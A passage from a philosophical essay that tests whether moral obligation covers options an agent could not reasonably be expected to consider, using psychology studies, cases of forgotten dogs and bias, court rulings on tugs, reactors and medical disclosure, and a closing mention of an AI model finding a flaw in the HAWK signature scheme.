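| Kill the rival | 90 | Permissible | Required | Forbidden |

The revision departs from consequentialism, since U forbids acts whatever their consequences. But it need not make every prohibition absolute. Schwenkler and Bierson point out that such a limit may exclude only doing certain things *for certain reasons*. For example, taking someone else's property may be off limits to a person who merely wants it, but not to a parent who has no other way to feed a starving child.

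Seidman suggests that reasons for conservatism also help explain the intuitions behind deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. They may explain why people resist thought experiments that offer only terrible choices, since a reasonable person would first look for a no-regrets option. But conservatism stops being reasonable when holding back does too much harm. The shopkeepers should therefore eventually think about leaving town, but a failing businessman should not think about murder even when his losses are severe.

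People easily confuse unlikely actions with unthinkable ones. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, found that adults often treat immoral and irrational events as impossible by default, and Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect for immoral acts. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* describes experiments with 240 actions in 12 stories. In one story, Emily realises that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She might lie that the cake is nut-free, which is immoral, or discover a nut-free cake in the house, which is improbable. Participants who had to answer within 1.55 seconds were more inclined than those who could take their time to say that immoral actions were not possible and that improbable actions were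 not permissible.

So a quick feeling that something "wasn't an option" doesn't show whether it was too remote or too bad. On the menu reading, a passer-by who performs the manoeuvre by luck acts wrongly. The results give a little reason to distrust this reading, since people in a hurry seem to condemn some acts merely for being unlikely. The evidence is weak, though, because Emily can hardly choose to discover a cake. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, conclude from a review of research that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. If so, an action can fail to come to mind because it is unlikely or because it has little value.

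### When the neglected option would save a life

The case for excusing the shopkeepers is weaker if more than money is at stake. Suppose something in the town's air is slowly poisoning their daughter. Nobody has detected it, and she will live only if the family leaves this month. The Walmart has just opened, and the couple still have good reasons not to consider leaving. The considerability condition therefore implies that they are not obliged to leave.

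A second couple across the street also have a shop and a daughter, and the air is poisoning her too. Their savings have almost run out, so they can reasonably be expected to consider leaving. They consider it but learn nothing about the air, and they sensibly decide to stay because a relative has offered them a loan. Leaving was in C and was by far the best option, so on all three readings they have violated an objective obligation, while the first couple have not.

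That is very hard to believe. The two girls had the same need to get away, and neither couple could have known about it. The only relevant difference between the parents is whether it was time to think about the future of a shop, and thinking about it would not have saved either child.

An objective consequentialist says that both couples ought to have left and that both have a complete excuse. Tucker, writing about people who settle for less than the best, reports a consensus that someone may appropriately choose the best option she is aware of if it is "good enough", and counts this as an epistemic excuse. However, staying was good enough given the evidence the parents had, but plainly not given all the facts.

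Both couples will probably say afterwards that they should have left, but this does not prove they were obliged to. Williams argues that whether a person did something can matter to her as much as whether she did it voluntarily. Parents can be tormented by what they did even if they broke no obligation.

Williams's account of emergencies gives more plausible verdicts. On this account, a general concern for people's vital interests becomes an obligation when someone faces an emergency. Neither couple faces one this month. If a doctor told them that something in the town was making the girls ill, both couples would have to think about leaving at once, however much they loved their shops. But the account treats the couples alike only because it lets their ignorance of the *air* affect their obligations, and the considerability condition was supposed to let only ignorance of options do that.

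A defender who wants to keep that restriction could narrow the condition so that it exempts people only from doing things they could not be expected to think of *at all*. On that version, both couples ought to have left, because they knew that they could, and the first had only set the idea aside. The passer-by would still have no obligation to use the manoeuvre. Seidman's reasons for setting an option aside would then affect how people should deliberate, but not what they are obliged to do.

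The holidaymakers are harder to classify. They have all heard of Cleveland and would recognise it as a possible destination if anyone mentioned it, but nobody would expect it to come up. If a week there would have saved one of their lives, the defender would have to say whether knowing that the city exists is enough to oblige them to go.

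## A dog forgotten in a hot car: what people can be expected to think of, and when they are to blame

The holidaymakers had all heard of Cleveland, but nobody would have expected them to think of it. People clearly should think of some other things they know about. The philosopher George Sher gives an example in *Who Knew?* (2009), a book about responsibility without awareness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes it. Alessandra drives to her children's school on a very hot day with the family's border collie in the back of the van. Collecting the children never takes long, so she leaves the dog there. This time she has to sort out a muddle over misbehaviour and a badly chosen punishment, which takes several hours, and she forgets the dog. When she and the children get back to the van, the dog is unconscious from the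 heat.

She never thought of going back, yet it seems obvious that she ought to have gone back. The considerability condition gives the same result, because she could reasonably be expected to think of the dog. Going back was therefore in C, the set of options she could be expected to consider. If it was also the best thing she could do, she was obliged to do it on all three readings (filter, menu and floor).

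Philosophers call this an unwitting omission, because she failed to do something without realizing it. Most people would also blame her, which is harder to explain. Nothing suggests that she didn't care about the dog. She also made no obvious earlier mistake, since leaving a dog for a couple of minutes doesn't seem wrong and she could not have predicted the delay.

### What she could have remembered

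According to a review of *Who Knew?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sher holds that someone who doesn't realise she is acting wrongly can still be responsible if she had evidence that she was, and her failure to recognise it fell below a standard that applies to her. The failure must also result from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. These need not be bad. For example, Alessandra may have forgotten the dog because she was so concerned for her children.

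The standard covers what Alessandra was able to recognise and had to recognise in order to do her duty. The considerability condition seems to need a standard like this, but using it may be circular. Whether she was obliged to go back would depend on whether we could expect her to think of going back, which would depend on whether she was obliged to. A defender can instead start from a general duty that nobody disputes, such as looking after the dog, and ask what she was able to think of that would have helped her fulfil it. The answer then depends mostly on what "able" means.

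According to Sher, Alessandra was able to remember the dog if she would have remembered it in an appropriate range of alternative situations. But it is hard to choose the range. Suppose that she would remember the dog on 98 out of 100 ordinary trips to the school, but on only 10 out of 100 afternoons as fraught as this one. She was able to remember if the range includes every trip, but it is doubtful that she was if it includes only fraught afternoons. Neil Levy raises this problem, and adds that counting her as able because she remembers in a single alternative situation would mean blaming too many blameless people.

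Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, relies more on what a person has managed before. Clarke promises over the phone to buy milk on the way home, but starts thinking about a paper and arrives without the milk. Clarke nearly always remembers such plans, even while thinking about work, and nothing on the way was shocking enough to make Clarke forget. Forgetting was therefore substandard for someone with Clarke's abilities in that situation, though it would not have been if there had been a gruesome accident on the way.

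However, a person's record can mislead us about what she is able to think of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that someone with an excellent memory may often forget things because she doesn't care about them. The self-absorbed passer-by from the first section may have walked past dozens of people in trouble without thinking of helping, but that doesn't show that she is unable to think of it. Better evidence would be how quickly she thinks of the phone when she needs an ambulance herself.

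Clarke's standard also helps with the regress that threatened the considerability condition, in which an obligation to act seemed to require an obligation to consider acting, and so on. Remembering is not an action, so Clarke denies that anyone can be obliged to do it. The standard is not merely an ideal either, since it would be ideal to remember even after a gruesome accident, when we might not expect it. We can expect an option to come to mind in the way we expect a healthy person to notice a loud noise, without supposing she has a duty to notice it. Rudy disagrees in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, holding that people can directly control their ignorance and that their moral obligations extend beyond intentional actions and omissions. Defenders of the condition have reason to prefer Clarke's view, because an obligation to be aware of an option might itself have to satisfy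 the condition.

### When a bad character hides an option

Alessandra had a lapse, but such failures are normal for the self-absorbed passer-by, and William FitzPatrick's account fits the passer-by better. FitzPatrick holds that people are culpable for their ignorance when it arises because, through vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity, they failed to inquire or reflect as they could reasonably have been expected to, given their abilities and social opportunities. His example is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are aggressive but permissible.

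Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect this of Mr Potter. In his view, we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from the considerations they accept, and nothing Mr Potter accepts gives him a reason to question his methods. If the considerability condition used Levy's standard, someone sufficiently self-absorbed would have no obligation to phone for an ambulance. The defender therefore has to agree with FitzPatrick that vices don't lower what others may expect.

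But a standard designed for vices may not cover Alessandra. *Blaming for Unreasonableness* argues that people are blameworthy for acting wrongly out of an unreasonable attitude that they can assess and adjust in light of reasons. On this view, the passer-by can be blamed for indifference, but Alessandra seems blameless because a failure of memory is not such an attitude. The defender's most natural solution is to ask in both cases whether the person had the mental ability to think of the option, regardless of whether inattention or selfishness kept her from using it.

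### Tracing blame to an earlier mistake

Some philosophers think that Alessandra is to blame only if she did something blameworthy earlier. Rudy sets out their argument with Gideon Rosen's example of a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient because she has not checked the patient's chart. She doesn't know that the transfusion is wrong, so she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for not knowing. She can't just decide to know things, so she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for whatever left her ignorant. Here that is her failure to check the chart, which is what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act". But if the surgeon didn't realise that she was failing to check it, she has an excuse for that too, unless she is to blame for a still earlier mistake. On this argument, she is to blame for the transfusion only if at some point she knowingly did wrong.

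Rosen, Levy and Michael Zimmerman argue that blame for what someone does in ignorance must go back to a knowing wrong. Since people rarely do wrong knowingly, they conclude that we are rarely justified in blaming anyone for what they do in ignorance. Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, denies that blame must always go back to a knowing wrong. In one of Clarke's examples, Ann runs a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. She was sober and driving within the speed limit, but she had just solved a problem at work and her attention had slipped. Clarke thinks she can be to blame for missing the sign even if she did nothing wrong beforehand, because she was able to see it and we reasonably expect drivers to see such signs.

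A less radical solution is to look harder for an earlier mistake. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* (Nelkin and Rickless 2017) defends a new version of tracing for cases like these, on which being aware of a *risk* of forgetting can be enough. Clarke thinks that setting a phone alert to buy milk would be close to compulsive, and Sher thinks that Alessandra had no duty to take such a precaution, but a dog's life matters much more than a carton of milk. Suppose that a delay of several hours happens on one school trip in 500, and that she would forget the dog in one out of five such delays. That is one disaster in 2,500 trips. If setting a reminder takes ten seconds, 2,500 reminders take about seven hours. That is too long to spend on saving one carton of milk, but not on saving a dog's life. So perhaps she should have set a reminder, even though the delay was unpredictable.

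Smith similarly argues that how much information a person ought to gather before acting depends on what else is at stake. Someone rescuing a toddler from a flooded storm drain may need to know how fast the water is moving, but should make a rough estimate because an accurate one would take too long.

None of this shows that Alessandra had no obligation to go back. The premises of the argument about the surgeon include that the transfusion was wrong and that the surgeon ought to have checked the chart, whether or not she realised it. The conclusion is only that we may not be entitled to blame her. Someone can accept all of this and still think that people constantly violate obligations they aren't thinking about. This separation of blame from obligation is the most serious problem for the considerability condition.

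### Excused, or never obliged

Clarke contrasts Ann with a truck driver who hits a child who has run into the road. The driver was obeying the law and could not reasonably have been expected to do anything that would have prevented the accident. But the two cases differ in many ways, so we need a pair that is more alike.

Suppose Nadia and Ruth are both stuck in the school behind a jammed door. Each has a dog in a hot van outside and the van's key in her pocket. In both vans, holding down the key's lock button for five seconds opens all the windows. Nadia does this every summer, but in the confusion she doesn't think of it. Ruth's van has the feature only because an engineer left it in by accident, and no manual mentions it. Neither woman presses the button, and both dogs collapse.

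According to the considerability condition, Nadia was obliged to press the button and Ruth was not. An objective consequentialist will say that both were obliged to press it. Ruth could have pressed it as easily as Nadia, and doing so would have been just as certain to save her dog. The only thing nobody could have expected of her was to think of it, and that is an excuse, because it protects her from blame for doing wrong.

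This objection is so strong because the defender needs excuses too. Under the condition, the rescuers at the mine still ought to have blocked shaft A, so the defender has to say that they acted wrongly but had an excellent excuse. If we can accept that description of the rescuers, it is hard to see why we can't accept it of Ruth.

The defender can point out that having an excuse doesn't prove there was an obligation. Bradley discusses David Copp's example of Aurelia, who cannot rescue a drowning man because sharks would attack her on the way. Copp thinks she isn't morally required to rescue him, though one could instead say that she ought to but has an excuse. Anyone who agrees with Copp accepts that some facts about an agent cancel an obligation without reducing the value of the act. The question is whether Ruth is in a similar position.

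Clarke's discussion of the milk suggests a way she might be. Clarke could not have bought the milk on purpose while unaware of the plan, but could have remembered the plan, and so was able to buy it. Nadia can likewise remember the button, perhaps by asking herself what the key does. Ruth can ask herself the same question, but she has nothing to remember. So the two women differ in ability, and not just in how much we would blame them. This is a problem for the defender, because the rescuers are like Ruth. They will not find out where the miners are by asking themselves, however long they try.

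Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, defends a stronger link between obligation and ability, on which "morally ought" implies "agentially can". A person can do something in this sense only if she can form the intention to do it in response to the reasons for doing it, and in a way that fits her current dispositions to respond to reasons. Ruth could have formed the intention to save her dog by pressing the button only if the right belief had popped into her head for no reason. Hicks would count that as something that happened to her, not an exercise of her agency. If Hicks's principle is correct, Ruth had no obligation to press the button, so she needs no excuse for failing to press it.

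But the principle gives the same result when people don't know which option is best. In Hicks's version of Jackson's doctor case, one drug is safe and the other might kill but would in fact cure. A careful doctor cannot respond to that fact, so giving the risky drug isn't agentially possible and the doctor is not obliged to do it. By the same reasoning, the rescuers are not obliged to block shaft A. Hicks treats the two kinds of ignorance alike. This is more consistent than the considerability condition, but it means giving up the claim that the facts alone determine how a person's options rank.

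The principle also implies that people who are currently incapable of acting well have surprisingly undemanding duties. If a grudge prevents someone from responding to the reasons for making amends with an enemy, she has no obligation to make amends today. Hicks adds that she may still be obliged to do something now, such as going to therapy, that would enable her to make amends later. The self-absorbed passer-by may have a similar obligation, but fulfilling it would come too late to help the man in the street.

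Advice creates a further problem for the condition. If the engineer is on the other side of the jammed door and shouts to Ruth, "You ought to hold down the lock button!", he seems to be right, and he seems to be telling her about an obligation she already had. According to the condition, however, she had no such obligation until she heard him. The defender can reply that "you ought to" often just recommends the best course, as when a friend says that you ought to try the soup. That is a fair point about the words, but a defender who makes it accepts that there is an ordinary "ought" that depends on all the facts, regardless of what anyone could be expected to consider.

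Bradley's account may explain why both sides seem partly right. Besides the ideal and deliberative senses of "ought", Bradley distinguishes a *hypological* sense, which people use to praise or blame. In this sense "ought" implies "can", unless the person is to blame for being unable. A student who went to the cinema instead of writing an essay still ought to hand one in. If we extend this from inability to options that nobody could be expected to think of, Ruth ought to have pressed the button in the ideal sense, but not in the hypological sense.

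That may be the best place for the considerability condition, but its defender would then have to stop saying that ignorance of options matters while ignorance of consequences does not. Nobody could hold the rescuers to blocking shaft A either, so they would have no hypological obligation to block it. As a claim about the objective ought, the condition seems to me less plausible than the simpler view that Ruth acted wrongly and had a complete excuse.

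### What people say about obligation and inability

In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), Buckwalter and Turri reported eight experiments in which participants read short stories about people who were unable to do something morally important. Participants said that these people were still obliged to do it, regardless of the kind of inability or how long it lasted, but were much less willing to blame them. If people judge overlooked options the same way, they will say that someone who didn't think of an option can still have been obliged to take it but is less to blame, as the excuse objection predicts.

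In the three experiments of *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016), by contrast, most participants said that a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep, but only when it was his own fault that he couldn't. That is close to Bradley's account of the student without an essay. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) then argued that Buckwalter and Turri's results were due to flaws in the design. With a revised design, their participants judged that obligation does depend on ability.

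If changes in the wording or the story can reverse the studies' results, participants may be switching between senses of "ought", and a majority for one answer doesn't show which sense matters to the dispute over the condition. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar worry about Sher's cases. Someone who says that a ferry pilot is responsible for hitting some rocks while daydreaming may mean that he should lose his licence, or may be wondering whether to stay friends with him. The studies also asked about people who *couldn't* do something. To test the condition, researchers would have to ask about people like Ruth, who could do it but couldn't be expected to think of it.

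Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame someone like Alessandra because the bad outcome leads them to assume that she didn't care enough. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray and colleagues (2019) found that people's judgments depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much concern she showed. This suggests that people apply a standard like Clarke's when they assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that they think people are obliged to do only what they can be expected to think of.

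### What comes to mind and what people may demand

Phillips and Cushman's studies, discussed in the last section, were about what people treat as possible by default. Other experiments have investigated which few options, out of a huge number, come to mind before people make a choice. In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) reported nine experiments with a total of 3,972 people in the United States. The options that came to mind tended to be ones that had been valuable in the past, even when their past value was irrelevant to the decision. Participants then compared these few options more carefully, using criteria that fitted the current situation.

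This is an efficient way to think, but it fails in predictable ways. People tend not to think of an option that is usually pointless, even when it suddenly becomes vital. On earlier visits to the school, Alessandra had probably never gained anything by breaking off a conversation to check on the van. If most parents in her position would also have forgotten the dog, a psychologist could have predicted that she would.

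A prediction like that doesn't settle what others may demand of her, but it does count against demanding that she rely on memory alone if hardly anyone's memory is good enough. Still, people who know that memory fails under strain can set a reminder or take the dog inside. The process described in the same research is useful when it keeps murder from coming to mind, as it usually does, but dangerous when it keeps Alessandra from thinking of her dog. So we can't determine the limits of C from what people typically think of.

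### Bias among professionals

Bias can also keep people from noticing options. Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, used the term "bounded ethicality" for the way ordinary psychological processes limit the ethical quality of people's decisions, often without their noticing. Someone can sincerely believe she is fair and still overlook what fairness requires.

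Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients with the same symptoms, all of whom would benefit from seeing a specialist. Half are native speakers of her language and half are immigrants with strong accents. She thinks of referring 90 of the native speakers but only 40 of the immigrants. She has never decided to treat them differently, and would be horrified to see the figures. Judging by these figures, she probably won't think of referring the next immigrant who comes in with those symptoms.

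If predictions fixed what we can expect of her, her bias would reduce what she owes to exactly the people it harms. Clarke's standard avoids this, because the referrals she does make show that she is able to think of them. Referral is in C for all 200 patients, and she is obliged to offer it to each of them if it is the best thing she can do. It is less clear whether she is to *blame* for the ones she misses. Kimberly Ferzan, a critic of punishing negligence who reviewed Sher's book for Jotwell, points out that people forget and fail to notice things all the time without showing any moral defect. But this doctor's lapses aren't random, and once she has seen the figures, she can no longer treat the next one as bad luck. She could use a checklist to make sure she considers a referral for every patient.

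Bias throughout a profession is harder to deal with. Suppose that for decades researchers studied a disease only in men. Women with the disease have different symptoms, which a cheap drug would treat, but no doctor could know this. A doctor who sends such a woman home has not had a lapse, because no amount of attention would have brought the drug to mind. Under the considerability condition, she had no obligation to prescribe it, so doctors owe these women less because other people neglected them. A defender of the condition can say that the researchers did wrong, since they could have been expected to think of including women. But the patient might reasonably insist that her doctor ought to have given her the drug, even if she doesn't blame the doctor for not knowing.

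## Radios, reactors and heart treatment: how courts decide which alternatives had to be considered

Doctors who have never studied a disease in women can all overlook a treatment for decades while still meeting their profession's standards. Courts face this problem in practice when a defendant says that nobody else in the business would have acted differently. They have to decide which alternatives a tug owner, a government agency or a doctor should have considered, and define "reasonable" precisely enough to settle the case.

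### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* each towed three barges of coal north from Virginia. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had sheltered at the Breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had heard radio forecasts of rising winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no forecasts, because the only radios on board were the masters' own and did not work properly.

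Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper, 53 F.2d 107 (S.D.N.Y. 1931)*, held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working receivers because carrying a radio was almost a universal practice on that coast. One captain had put the figure at 90 per cent of tugs. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*) upheld the result but not the reason. He found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because only one company did so and the rest left it to their crews. Whether a practice is common can therefore depend on how one describes it, since Coxe counted tugs that carried a radio and Hand counted owners who supplied one.

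Hand did not think the lack of a custom helped the owner. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but an industry cannot set its own standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". This second remark goes further than the case required, since some tugs did have radios. In that situation, Hand thought, a court can at least say that those who considered the device necessary were right and the others were too slack.

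The radio was an easy case in other ways. A suitable set cost little and was fairly reliable. Tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges can hardly manoeuvre, so they depend on early warning, and they could learn of some dangers only from the forecasts. Hand later expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), under which a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and a barge with its coal is worth $50,000. The radio is then worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of losing a barge by more than one in 500.

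But this formula only covers whether an owner should buy a radio once he has thought of it, not whether he should have thought of it. Here he obviously should have, because his own masters had brought radios aboard and, as Coxe remarked, people were using them in almost every field by 1928. Hand's inference that the other owners were too slack because some had thought of radios would be much weaker if one ingenious company had been using a device that nobody else had heard of. Similarly, even if a few surgeons know the manoeuvre that would have saved the collapsed man in the street, the passer-by isn't slack for failing to think of it.

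### Energy conservation as an alternative to a reactor

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to publish a statement of a major project's environmental effects and of the alternatives to it. The current wording, quoted by Wedeking (2025) in *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast*, requires a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose. The range must also include not going ahead with the project.

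The best-known ruling on how far agencies must look for alternatives is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978). The Court decided two disputes about nuclear plants together, and the argument over alternatives came from the one about a plant that Consumers Power wanted to build in Michigan. The D.C. Circuit, which heard that case first, noted in 1976 that the environmental statement covered several non-nuclear ways of generating power but no way of reducing demand for it. Opponents known as Saginaw argued that this made the statement defective. The licensing board answered that conservation was outside its remit and that the real question was which generating technology was best.

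The appeals court sent the decision back to the regulator, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) quotes the justices' complaint of "judicial intervention run riot". They held that, because time and resources are limited, an agency's statement is not inadequate merely because it omits some "alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". The Court judged the board by what people knew when it made its decision. Before the oil shortages of 1973, few officials had thought seriously about saving energy.

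In November 1973, the regulator accepted that certain conservation issues belonged in licensing proceedings. Later boards thus had to consider an alternative that the earlier board had been free to ignore, although saving energy might have been just as good a substitute for the plant all along. Under the considerability condition, too, what an agent can be required to do changes as ideas spread, even if the value of doing it stays the same.

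The justices also expected opponents to explain their proposals well enough for the agency to know what they wanted it to examine, rather than make cryptic remarks about things it ought to look into. A defender of the condition could apply this rule to the passer-by who hears only that *some* series of presses and turns would restore the man. That remark need not add anything to C, the set of options she can be expected to consider, but detailed instructions would.

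A year later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1979) considered whether the regulator should have compared the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant with more alternative sites. The court observed that no single rule determines how many alternatives an agency must study, or of what kinds. Deciding this requires judgement, and the Supreme Court has since made it clearer that the decision is mainly the agency's.

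SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises the Court's 8–0 ruling of May 2025. The appeals court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board for not considering the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of a planned railway in Utah. The justices held that the Act did not require the board to study those effects and that the appeals court should have given the board substantial deference. The case was about effects, but the Court's reasoning also applies to alternatives. In a passage quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*, the Court told judges not to micromanage an agency's choices about "feasible alternatives" if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

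Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Fredrikson, a law firm, points out that Justice Sotomayor thought the result followed from precedent, and it expects lower courts to disagree about this too. Agencies were already winning before. According to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, the Supreme Court has decided eighteen cases under the Act, and environmental plaintiffs have lost every one.

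When judges defer to an agency, they ask only whether a reasonable agency could have thought its list of alternatives was enough, even if they would have examined others themselves. That may be a sensible way to divide the work between judges and engineers, but it would be a poor model for the considerability condition, because a self-absorbed passer-by should not get the benefit of the doubt about how much she needed to think about.

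Another difficulty is that alternatives must serve the proposal's purpose, so whoever states the purpose can rule out an option without arguing that it is worse. Using less electricity is an alternative if the purpose is to make sure that people have enough, but not if the purpose is to generate more. The licensing board's "real question" had much the same effect as Dudley's short list in the lifeboat, which left out waiting for a ship.

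### Ten possible treatments and four reasonable ones

Neil McCulloch died in April 2012, aged 39, the day after he left a Scottish hospital. He had gone in with severe chest pains, and tests had pointed to pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Dr Labinjoh, a consultant cardiologist, saw him four days before he died. He told her he had no chest pain, and she did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. His family sued the health board, arguing that she should at least have told him about this treatment.

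British doctors have to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. The UK Supreme Court established this in *Montgomery* (2015), after a doctor failed to tell a diabetic woman that she had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. A risk is material if a reasonable patient would care about it, so doctors do not have the final say on which risks are material. McCulloch's family wanted judges to decide which *alternatives* are reasonable as well.

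Hamblen and Burrows (2023) rejected this for a unanimous court in *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)*. A doctor need not mention a treatment that she does not consider a reasonable alternative, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. Judges may overrule that opinion only in the rare case where it cannot withstand logical analysis. One expert would normally have prescribed anti-inflammatories even to a patient without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. Another thought the drugs would only relieve pain and posed some danger to a man with stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, so Dr Labinjoh won on this point.

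The judges gave the example of a condition with ten treatments, each of which some responsible body of doctors regards as possible. The patient's own doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and responsible colleagues would agree. She must tell the patient about all four, including the one she recommends, and explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each. She must also mention having no treatment if that is reasonable. She does not have to mention the other six, but she may not narrow the four to the ones she prefers.

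All ten treatments belong in C, the set of options the doctor can be expected to consider, because she has to think about the six she rejects before she can reject them on their merits. The other four are those she must *mention*, and some of the court's reasons for requiring only those are about communication. Patients understand less if doctors bombard them with every conceivable treatment, and doctors who fear being sued might do that. The considerability condition is closest to an earlier stage, which asks which treatments a doctor should know about. Even the family accepted that professional opinion settles this.

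As a post on a BMJ blog explains, the reasonable patient's view therefore matters only to the disclosure of risks, and the reasonable doctor's view determines the alternatives. A patient's options can thus depend on which doctor she sees, since another doctor, with equally respectable support, might choose a different four from the same ten. Suppose that the best treatment on the first doctor's list would in fact be worth 70 and the best on the second doctor's list 85. If these lists set the minimum that each doctor owed, the first would owe her patient less than the second owed an identical patient. A court can accept that, since it only has to decide whether a doctor was negligent, but it would be strange if what patients are morally owed varied in the same way.

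### When common practice is a defence

| | Tug owners | Federal agencies | Doctors choosing which treatments to mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is reasonable? | The court | The agency, within broad limits | Responsible professional opinion |
| What can raise the standard? | A large loss that a cheap device would prevent | Wider knowledge of a feasible alternative, or a clear explanation of it | New information about the patient, or a change in professional opinion |
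| Does common practice settle it? | No, though it is evidence | No, though it matters what people knew at the time | Mostly, and the practice need not be the usual one |

The rules applied to the tugs and to the doctors differ most when opinion is divided. Suppose 30 doctors in 100 order a certain medical test and 70 do not, and each group has respectable reasons. By Hand's reasoning, a judge could side with the 30 and find the 70 negligent. Under the professional test, neither group is negligent, and those who left out the medical test would still be protected if they were only 30 in 100.

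American courts have occasionally applied Hand's approach to medicine. Syfert's list of later decisions includes one that cites *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington State court held ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient's eye pressure, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma. That is close to a real case of universal disregard, but it is unusual, because professional custom normally counts for much more in American malpractice law. Another decision on the list warns judges not to conclude without good reason that a whole industry has lagged behind.

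Being told about an option also matters less in the doctors' case. In an example Hamblen and Burrows considered, a doctor knows that responsible colleagues would prescribe a drug that she does not think reasonable, and she still has no duty to mention it. Saginaw's complaint might have counted for more if it had been more specific, but the two rules are compatible, because a clear suggestion can oblige someone to consider an option without obliging her to agree that it is reasonable.

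Hand's rule seems the better model for the considerability condition. If common practice fixed what people can be expected to consider, members of a profession could reduce their obligations by never thinking about some of their patients. But common practice is good evidence of what a conscientious person would think of, particularly when people have strong incentives to find something better and still haven't.

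Hand's rule does not help the women whose disease nobody had studied. A court could require tug owners to install radios because radios were on sale, but no standard of prudence would have led an ordinary doctor to prescribe a drug whose effect on these patients nobody had discovered.

### From liability to obligation

Lawyers often call the reasonable person's standard objective because it does not depend on what the defendant actually thought. But it does depend on what someone in the defendant's position could have known, so it is different from the objective ought. The rulings therefore support the considerability condition less than they first appear to, because courts excuse ignorance of consequences as readily as ignorance of options.

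The tugs are the clearest example of this. Any master could be expected to consider sheltering at the Breakwater, and doing so would have saved the barges. On all three readings of the condition, the masters objectively ought to have sheltered there, whether or not they could hear the forecast. Coxe disagreed. He thought the sky and the barometer had not given them enough reason to stop, so the charge of negligence had to fail unless they had a duty to carry radios.

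Hamblen and Burrows also explicitly argued that the same test should govern risks and alternatives, because identifying either calls for professional judgement. They relied on an earlier case in which surgeons did not have to warn a woman about chronic pain after a hysterectomy, because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand the risk well enough. The American statute likewise requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects as well as a reasonable range of alternatives. If these rules were a guide to morality, they would support perspectivism, on which what people ought to do depends on their evidence, over a condition that makes an exception only for options they could not reasonably be expected to consider.

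An objective consequentialist can accept all the rulings without accepting either view. The rulings settle who pays for a lost barge, whether an agency has to redo its study and whether a doctor was negligent. Judges have good reasons to keep such rules predictable, but those reasons don't establish which act would have been right. The UK Supreme Court never had to decide whether ibuprofen would have saved Neil McCulloch, which is what an objective consequentialist would want to know. The American statute requires agencies to study alternatives but not to choose the best one, so an agency can build the wrong plant while fully complying with the statute.

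Courts sometimes find a failure and then ask whether it was excused, instead of saying that there was no duty. Hand found that the lost barges were unfit for the voyage because they sank in an ordinary March gale, whatever their owner believed. Under its contracts with the cargo owners, the barge company had an excuse if it had used reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy, but it had barely inspected the pumps. An objective consequentialist similarly says that Ruth failed by not pressing the button that would have opened her van's windows, but that she may have an excuse.

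## AI agents that find what people overlook: whose limits set the standard

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found a serious weakness in HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026), the model found it in about 60 hours while working with one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Suppose exposing the weakness was the best thing a reviewer could have done in 2025. Under the considerability condition, whether any reviewer was obliged to do it depends on how much searching we may expect, and from whom.

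### What the reviewers could have found

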